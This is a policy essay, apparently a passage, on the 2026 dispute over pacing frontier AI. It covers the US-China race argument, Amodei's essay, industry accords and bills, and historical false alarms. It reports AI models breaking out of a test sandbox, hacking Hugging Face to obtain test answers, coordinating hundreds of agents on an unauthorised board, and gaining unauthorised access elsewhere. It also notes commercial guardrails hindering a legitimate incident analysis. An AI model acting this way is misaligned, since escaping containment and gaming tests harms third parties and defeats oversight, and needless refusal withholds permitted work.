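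This rough calculation supports the race argument against a long pause by one country alone. A few months' lead might also matter more when AI does most of the research on better AI and each month brings more progress. But the calculation gives almost no support for using the argument against smaller measures. A safety test that delayed every release by two weeks would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and the loss would not grow with later releases. Publishing a safety plan would use up none of it. Chinese developers also have to follow rules, including the approval process for chatbots.

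### Whether there is a race at all

Some critics reject the premise that there is a race with China. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. It argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, that the strongest versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people who spread it profit from it. It describes the real race to AGI as one between companies, most of them American. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, collects many ways to challenge the comparison with the Cold War.

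China's government is competing hard in AI, so "a fiction" goes too far. It announced its ambition to lead in 2017, before most American politicians had said anything about a race. The same work's notes cite the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest a trillion yuan in AI, and a news report that the authorities had told leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States. The critics have a stronger case when they deny that Beijing is running a crash programme for superintelligence, which the most dramatic arguments for haste depend on. Even so, an American general may not care much whether a Chinese model that is excellent at hacking came from a national plan or from a company seeking customers.

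The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats both races as real, the one between a handful of companies and the one between two superpowers, and finds that only money and physical limits restrain either. This is probably the most accurate of the descriptions, and it creates a problem for the American companies that cite China. Each has reason to fear a nearby rival that is days or weeks behind, and a rule that slowed them all equally would remedy that race without changing who was ahead.

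A race that began as an exaggeration can become real once enough people believe in it, as Rendall and colleagues fear. The export controls show how this might happen. American officials imposed them because they feared Chinese AI, and Chinese developers responded by learning to use less computing power and rely less on American suppliers. But it is hard to know how much of this they would have done anyway, just as it is hard to know how much of their work on the hydrogen bomb the Soviets would have done without Truman's announcement.

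Defenders of racing can fairly ask what the critics would do if they were wrong about Beijing. The United States could lose an advantage with real military value, and might not regain it, if it held back and then found that China had not. The critics' best answer is to offer verified limits on both sides, but in June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of such an agreement.

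## The dispute over slowing AI, July to December 2026

Few signers of the 2023 pause letter were training the largest AI models. In the second half of 2026, the main warnings came from people who were training them, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. It was hard to call these people timid, so critics mostly accused them of self-interest. Some AI developers had long argued that they could not slow down because China would not. They now began to discuss how much they could slow down before China caught up.

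### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI system had broken into its computers with no human directing it. The company reported the attack to the police before it knew whose system was involved. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, and that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

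OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and told them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI meant to keep the models off the internet, but they found a flaw that let them get online, then broke into Hugging Face because it stored the solutions to the test. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus took some comfort that the models were only trying to cheat on a test and had not set themselves some larger goal. He still called the incident a wake-up call.

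Some people suspected a publicity stunt. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel called OpenAI's account "very good storytelling". He thought that talk of a model going rogue made the product seem almost alive and shifted blame from the company to the software.

An outside investigation made the first suspicion, that the story was invented for publicity, harder to believe. Outside checks would normally shrink an invented story, but this one found a larger attack than people had thought. On August 26, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had previously thought there were one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages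 and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, said that the models had also broken into parts of the company's own research systems.

Klingebiel's point about blame is more convincing. OpenAI chose to weaken the safeguards, and it left the flaw that let the models reach the internet. That is a reason to worry about how companies run such tests, but it doesn't make the attack less real.

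Hugging Face wanted AI to help it analyse the attack, but the guardrails on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic hindered this, so it used a Chinese model instead. People who fear that safety rules will do harm can cite this as an example.

Late in July, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, which thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request for government support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter that senior people from all the major Western laboratories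 had signed.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in a post that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views about a week later, when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it.

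Coxon expected people to call his warning a marketing stunt, and said in his next post that it was not one. He said that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press, and that he had heard them express more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had quit shortly before Coxon and complained that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

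Coxon had given up a job at a company that was preparing to sell its shares, so greed is an unlikely motive. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) suggested another motive, saying that alarm about AI had become "a route to celebrity and political influence". It also asked Coxon which decisions had endangered people, what evidence showed the danger, and which safeguards would have helped. Those are good questions, and Coxon did not answer them by resigning. Mok made a similar complaint about Hubinger's 10%, a personal estimate that outsiders cannot check. He thought such numbers mostly reinforce what people already believe.

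### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

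His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He granted that nobody was hurt and the economic harm was minimal, but argued that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. The weak point of this argument from a near miss is the forecast that such abilities were only six to twelve months away. He also refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, saying that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Three days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

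Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
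3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei opposed halting the training of models. He wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal for a pause because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them for signs of danger, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research and wrote that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

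This argument starts from a point that advocates of racing had long made, that safety research needs advanced models to study, but reaches the opposite conclusion. People could use the same reasoning to put off slowing down indefinitely, since next year's models will always be better to study than this year's. Amodei therefore needed to show that 2026 was the right time to stop waiting. His best evidence is the July attack, because nobody had a swarm of hacking agents to examine in 2023.

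### The condition about China

Amodei added the condition that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage in which he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thought China could use such a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-run drones.

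The condition limits how much time the plan can gain. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep up their usual pace, they will reach any given level of ability seven months after the Americans would have at full speed. However the Americans organise the slowdown, they can delay by at most seven months without letting China get there first, which is less than the year or two Amodei wanted.

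A slowdown could gain more time if Chinese progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk's December analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones, reuse methods that Americans have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. On these figures, a slowdown could gain somewhere between seven and 14 months, because Chinese companies would still have some American work to copy. That might just reach the shorter end of what Amodei wanted. Gaining more time would require an agreement with China.

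ChinaTalk is more hopeful and concludes that the United States could regulate AI without such an agreement and probably keep its lead. It says that limiting the computing power companies use, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink that lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models for longer safety tests might not shrink it at all, because if American companies delayed every release by six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for models to learn from. But delayed releases don't slow the growth of AI's abilities inside the laboratories, which is what worried Amodei, and they don't stop spies or gossip.

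Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop, but he found a contradiction in the essay. Amodei feared that AI would escape human control, yet he assumed that in China the same systems would obediently serve the state. Amodei's partial answer was that Chinese projects would also run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That is an odd claim in an essay prompted partly by an American company's failure to prevent those risks.

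The condition also affects how China behaves. Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which Beijing might take to mean that its time to act was running out. Bauschard cites a warning in a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of "agitating for an AI Cold War" even as Amodei swore he wasn't.

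### Why the builders were warning

Three of Amodei's main rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now runs his AI business, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that they needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. He had published his own essay in July, proposing an industry body to test the most advanced models before release.

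The messages came so quickly that they almost seemed coordinated to Mok. They may have been, but the companies had also been moving in this direction for weeks. *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, reported that OpenAI had paused training on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks because its agents were behaving in unintended ways. OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks.

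The warning now came from the builders, probably for several reasons. They could see things outsiders could not, such as how much of the research AI was doing. The incidents had happened in their own laboratories, and they faced liability for the next one. They were also still in the prisoner's dilemma of 2023, in which none of them dared to slow down alone, so they had reason to ask publicly for a rule that would bind everyone. The employees had said much the same in July.

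Public statements don't bind anyone. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter while starting an AI company, and in May 2026 he was one of the people who talked to Trump just before the White House called off its order on AI and cybersecurity. A rival would be unwise to slow down because of a three-word statement from him. Outside evaluators matter because they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises.

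The companies also disagreed about what they could do together. Amodei wanted the government to exempt them from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products. Altman thought they could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of entities control AI.

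All this changed how the builders used the race argument. In his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries would simply keep going. In a paper on the 2028 contest with China, Anthropic had urged America not to squander its advantage. By September Amodei still thought that China would keep going, but he now treated America's lead as time the companies could use for safety. Altman went further and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both men still believed that coming second would be terrible, but they no longer concluded that they had to go as fast as possible.

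### Trump, Bessent and Huang

Trump first replied on Sunday, September 13. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were bringing up scenarios that would not happen, and said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He summed up the argument as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On Monday he added the words "hoax" and "SICK conspiracy".

The slogan assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which Amodei doubted. Chinese experts made the same objection in the state-run *Global Times*, arguing that no winner could escape the shared risks (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Trump answered that the danger is imaginary, so his argument for racing depended on his charge of alarmism. Someone who accepts the argument for racing but thinks even a modest loss of control is possible has no reason to accept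 the slogan.

Trump partly conceded that there was something to fear. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", whereas a hoax would need no guardrail. He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things. ABC News notes that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. In these posts Trump was also arguing about who should control AI companies, and the weakness of his answer is that the technology will remain after a president leaves office.

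Jensen Huang of Nvidia was recording a podcast that Monday when Trump called him. Huang put the call on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Huang may be sincere, but Nvidia sells chips, and shares fell that morning partly because investors expected lower demand for them.

Bessent's position shows how little the two sides disagreed about China. Amodei cited him as an ally on the danger of a Chinese lead, while Bessent's boss, President Trump, was accusing people who wanted to slow down of pleasing China. Amodei was in some ways stricter than Trump. He asked the government to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from training on American models without permission. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump, who had already agreed to let China buy the H200 chip,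 had so far avoided harsher measures against smuggling. He was cautious partly because China could cut off the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic had filed draft paperwork in early June for a sale of shares, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It was ahead of its rivals and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that it was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Critics could therefore suspect that Amodei was advertising his product's power, or that he wanted rules that would keep his company in front.

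The advertising theory is the weaker of the two. Investors may well like to hear that a product is powerful, but Amodei also told them that it should improve more slowly and that Anthropic's own tests had gone wrong. That weekend, Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons for the delay, but it fits poorly with the theory that he was trying to profit from fear.

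The theory about rules is harder to dismiss, because if every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Blaze, like Andreessen, argued that regulation favours large firms, and added that these firms can also influence the standards.

Karpf and The Blaze shared this suspicion but drew opposite conclusions from it. The Blaze concluded that Americans should be wary of letting governments limit how fast companies innovate. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a race driven by commercial incentives was dangerous, and denied that anything about AI's future was inevitable, but he objected to letting Amodei and his industry regulate themselves. A warner's self-interest supports having someone else write the rules at least as strongly as it supports having no rules.

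The Blaze also pointed to 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI and the company held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. "GPT-2 didn't destroy civilization," it wrote. But nobody had said that it would, and the harms feared in 2019 were much smaller. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that people had used its models for scams, fraud and influence operations. The warning about GPT-2 seems to have been several years early, and wrong about which model would be good enough to do the harm. That is a fair reason to doubt Amodei's six to twelve months, but not to doubt the danger altogether.

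Amodei mainly answered that Anthropic had studied the risks and asked for regulation for years, even when people accused it of hype or of seeking rules that would benefit it. He later said that it had often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission, a claim outsiders can't easily check. His offer to let evaluators in is more persuasive, because METR's staff could see what is happening in the laboratory and his motives would matter less.

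The critics got better evidence in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *AI #191*, a newsletter by thezvi, described the draft as similar to the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, but weaker. Although thezvi mostly sympathises with Anthropic's warnings, he thought the company's first attempts to explain itself only made the situation seem worse. A company may have honest reasons to prefer a weaker bill, such as a better chance of passing it, but one that says the danger is months away should have trouble explaining why the rules ought to be softer than those legislators had already proposed.

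### Beijing's reply

On September 14, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that an editorial in *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The Decoder, a German publication, had already used the same phrase in June about an earlier essay by Amodei.

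The Chinese accusation of fearmongering concerned a different fear from Trump's. Chinese officials objected to the warning about China and did not say that the danger of AI was a hoax. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws rapidly and at scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He feared hostile foreigners using AI, rather than AI escaping everybody's control. That fear can just as easily make a government want better AI of its own as limits on AI.

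Eric Xu, a senior executive at the Chinese technology company Huawei, made a remark of the second kind when he said that Chinese firms may need to speed up in order to feel the risks. This is close to Amodei's reason for not pausing in 2023, which was that people learn little about the dangers of strong models from weak ones. If Chinese developers agree, they have a reason to refuse any limits until they have caught up. Under Amodei's condition, the Americans would have to stop slowing down at about that point.

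Beijing also issued a safety framework for AI that September, and Chinese experts told *Global Times* that their country was developing its rules and its technology in parallel. This counts against the belief that only Americans worry about safety. But domestic rules are not an offer to slow down, and American inspectors could not use them to check what a Chinese laboratory was doing.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it advanced chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's essay has no easy answer. The chip controls make a slowdown at home safer for America, but they also give China less reason to join one. A government might still accept both the controls and a slowdown if it feared a loss of control enough. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they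 agreed to limit their missiles while trying hard to keep technology from each other.

### What companies and governments did

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The US and Chinese governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei later applauded the move. The hotline does not limit AI development, but a country is less likely to mistake a runaway system for an attack if its rival warns it.

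On September 29, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
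- an internal team that tests those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members who oversee the rest

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Nadella attended the ceremony but did not sign.

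Trump and Huang had therefore signed a document that treats misbehaving AI as a problem worth four layers of checks. They may have changed their minds a little, or thought it harmless to sign. The accord does not mention pace, so it does not address the argument for racing ahead. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying at the same event that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably not" a second place.

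The evaluators began work that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

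This is the clearest change the dispute produced, because outsiders previously had to rely mostly on what a company chose to tell them. But it depends on a few small organisations, and one of them, METR, works at both companies. The guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed what they called METR's monopoly on trust, and doubted that any such arrangement would survive without legislation. Evaluators who work at a company by invitation may also hesitate to offend it, whereas bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as his precedent, have legal backing.

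No company publicly committed to slower progress. OpenAI's pause of about two weeks had come before the essay, and thezvi notes in *AI #196* that by late November it had released an improved version of the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The companies might have moved even faster without the September promises, but nothing they published shows that they would have.

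### What they only proposed

By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan), as revised | No binding federal safety standards |
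| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, would have overridden state rules permanently, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. In December none of the three leading bills was law, and none would have overridden a stronger state law. They no longer included the single national rule that the industry had demanded, often citing the race with China.

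Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government do what Amodei called for in his title. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in January 2027, they would not have applied until the middle of 2028. Amodei's forecast put the arrival of a swarm that could seize the internet between March and September 2027. Those measures would start too late for that, though they might start just in time if the swarm arrived a year or two later than he forecast.

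On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which was also Amodei's first concern. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 is a sensible place to try because China and the United States both belong to it. But Burnham put international principles ahead of a British law, so Britain had not yet enacted what he was asking other countries to agree to.

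In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the most advanced AI in general. Amodei said that Anthropic had voluntarily begun to follow parts of this.

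He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is hard to reconcile with his fear of authoritarian states, which would presumably carry on, and he did not explain how the company would resolve this conflict.

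A legal speed limit also needs some way to measure speed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and a guest on *ModelTalk*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred the word "pacing" to "pause". In November OpenAI offered perplexity as a possible measure. It published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and suggested that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. It is easy to calculate, but it describes only the early stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. A company could hold perplexity steady while later training made the same model much better at hacking.

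## How often warnings were false, and how often restraint held

Critics who called the AI warnings of 2023 and 2026 hysterical often argued that people have always feared new machines and that the fears came to nothing. Those who said that nobody could stop AI assumed that companies and countries build whatever is useful to them. Researchers have collected historical cases to try to check how often each claim has been true.

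### Bicycle face

Pessimists Archive, which Andreessen cited in 2023, is a podcast and website about old fears of new inventions. In *The Bicycle*, its host, Jason Feifer, quotes an 1894 New York Times story that blamed cycling for "general lunacy and homicidal mania". Doctors warned that wind and effort would freeze a rider's features into a permanent "bicycle face". A hatter wanted Congress to make every cyclist buy two felt hats a year. By 1897, though, American doctors were taking insane patients on bicycle rides to calm them.

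Some of these stories are poor evidence. The Times story also said that hundreds of English cyclists had each killed ten to twenty people, so its author was probably joking. Other fears came true. Moralists worried that bicycles would free women from their chaperones. Bicycles did, and Susan B. Anthony praised them for it. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, makes a similar point about coffee houses, which did breed revolutionaries. A forecast can be accurate even if later generations are glad that it came true.

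The best evidence in Pessimists Archive concerns jobs, because people made much the same prediction for a century and it kept failing. John Maynard Keynes described "technological unemployment" as a new disease, Albert Einstein blamed machines for the distress of the Depression, and Jeremy Rifkin predicted a world without work in his 1995 book *The End of Work*. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had plagued people for 150 years and had always proved groundless. This record is a good reason to doubt the next forecast of mass unemployment, unless the new machines differ in some way that matters. A comment under the article suggests that AI does differ, because it automates thinking itself and so may displace people as cars displaced horses.

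City AM's opinion piece *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* claims that the fear of mass unemployment or other widespread hardship from a new technology "has never once proved correct". One of its examples is the Luddites, who wrecked textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. Britain grew rich afterwards, but many hand knitters and weavers fell into poverty, as they had feared.

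The archive also leaves out dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a hand-picked scare therefore proves almost nothing. Everybody already knew that some past fears were groundless, and anyone looking for one would find it. A critic would have to show that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander admits that his own side hand-picks examples too. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one, but that story shows only that experts can be wrong.

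### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to study false alarms systematically. An earlier volume had described dangers that governments ignored, and its editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

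They then compared each case with the current science, starting with reviews by international bodies. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected danger, and scientists must since have become highly confident (at least 67% sure) that the danger did not exist. Sorting their list by verdict gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
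|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Governments never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and the United States required a warning label from 1977, but the mechanism turned out not to apply to people. The other three false alarms were about a corn disease that officials expected to ruin the 1971 harvest, the safety of irradiated food for consumers, and the swine flu of 1976.

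Four out of 88, or less than 5%, is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. The sample consists of warnings those critics disliked, and leaves out dangers everyone accepts and scares everyone has forgotten.

The definitions also keep the count of false warnings low. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong, and it frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. Hansen and Tickner don't count it because no government restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 cases excluded for this reason would raise the total to 15, but that would be too many, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. Hansen and Tickner also count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, so a badly exaggerated warning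 could still count as real.

They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They are less careful when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, since they didn't count missed dangers in the same way. Their study supports a narrower conclusion. Critics of regulation's own lists of overreactions included about seven real dangers for every clear false alarm, which is still awkward for anyone making the charge of alarmism.

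### Warnings that people acted on

One of the 28 real dangers was the loss of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book treated as a scare. The ozone warning is also the best-known example of a self-defeating warning, one that looks false only because people acted on it.

In June 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

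The industry's replies included most forms of the alarmism charge. The chairman of DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, called the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense", according to History of Information. The head of a spray-valve company complained to Rowland's university. A trade magazine implied that the two chemists were Soviet agents (EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*). New Statesman (2012) reports that colleagues shunned Rowland because he campaigned for a ban, and that hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade. James Lovelock, who had first detected CFCs in the open air, asked for a "bit of British caution".

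DuPont also made a more reasonable argument in a full-page advertisement in 1975, asking for more facts before anyone "hypothesized" a valuable industry "out of existence". Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so waiting for proof meant the damage would continue long after the proof arrived.

The proof came from Antarctica, where British scientists found that springtime ozone had fallen by as much as 35% since the 1960s. An expedition led by Susan Solomon then showed that CFCs were the cause (Science History Institute's *Mario Molina*). In 1987, 13 years after the warning, about 40 countries agreed to phase out the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations later ratified. The United Nations estimated that this prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts (cited by the Collaborative on Health and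 the Environment, 2013).

Those figures depend on what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world in which companies kept making more CFCs each year. In that world, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The simulation is convincing because the chemistry is well understood and scientists had already measured the early damage.

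The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banks, power grids and aircraft. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on January 1 very little went wrong.

The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared far less than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious failures. Many small American businesses that had done nothing also coped. People who had worked on the repairs answered that unprepared countries used software that American suppliers had already corrected, and that the less computerised ones had fewer systems at risk. Some faulty programs did cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a computer gave more than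 150 pregnant women an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

The repairs probably prevented a lot of expensive trouble in banks and government offices, which ran their own old programs. The predictions of falling aircraft would probably have been wrong even without the repairs. But there was no unrepaired set of the world's computers for comparison, so people who credit the repairs and people who think the warnings were exaggerated can both still cite the quiet New Year as evidence. A claim that a past warning was self-defeating should be supported by something like Newman's simulation.

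### How likely a warning has to be

Whether to act on the next warning depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on how often past warnings were false. The 1976 swine flu warning is a useful example because it was a false alarm and officials recorded its consequences.

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the deadly influenza of 1918. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group called the plan overly alarmist, and it was right. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, with 107 cases and six deaths reported by mid-December.

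Let p be the chance of an epidemic, as it looked in the spring of 1976. The influenza epidemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If a new one would have been as bad, and vaccination would have prevented half of the loss, the programme was worth its price when:

p × ½ × $3.9 billion > $135 million

That holds when p is above about 7%. The actual cost, including lawsuits, was roughly $224 million, which raises the threshold to about 11%. Adjusting the 1968 figure for inflation would lower both thresholds by more than a third. On these numbers, the vaccine would still be about worth buying if nine out of ten such warnings were false.

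Officials had reason to make a higher estimate, because no new strain of influenza had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner therefore doubt that the decision was an overreaction. But that calculation compares the programme only with doing nothing. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were signs of an epidemic. That would have avoided the side effects, although the government's disease control chief thought the vaccine would take too long to distribute. There was also early evidence that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four had even minor symptoms.

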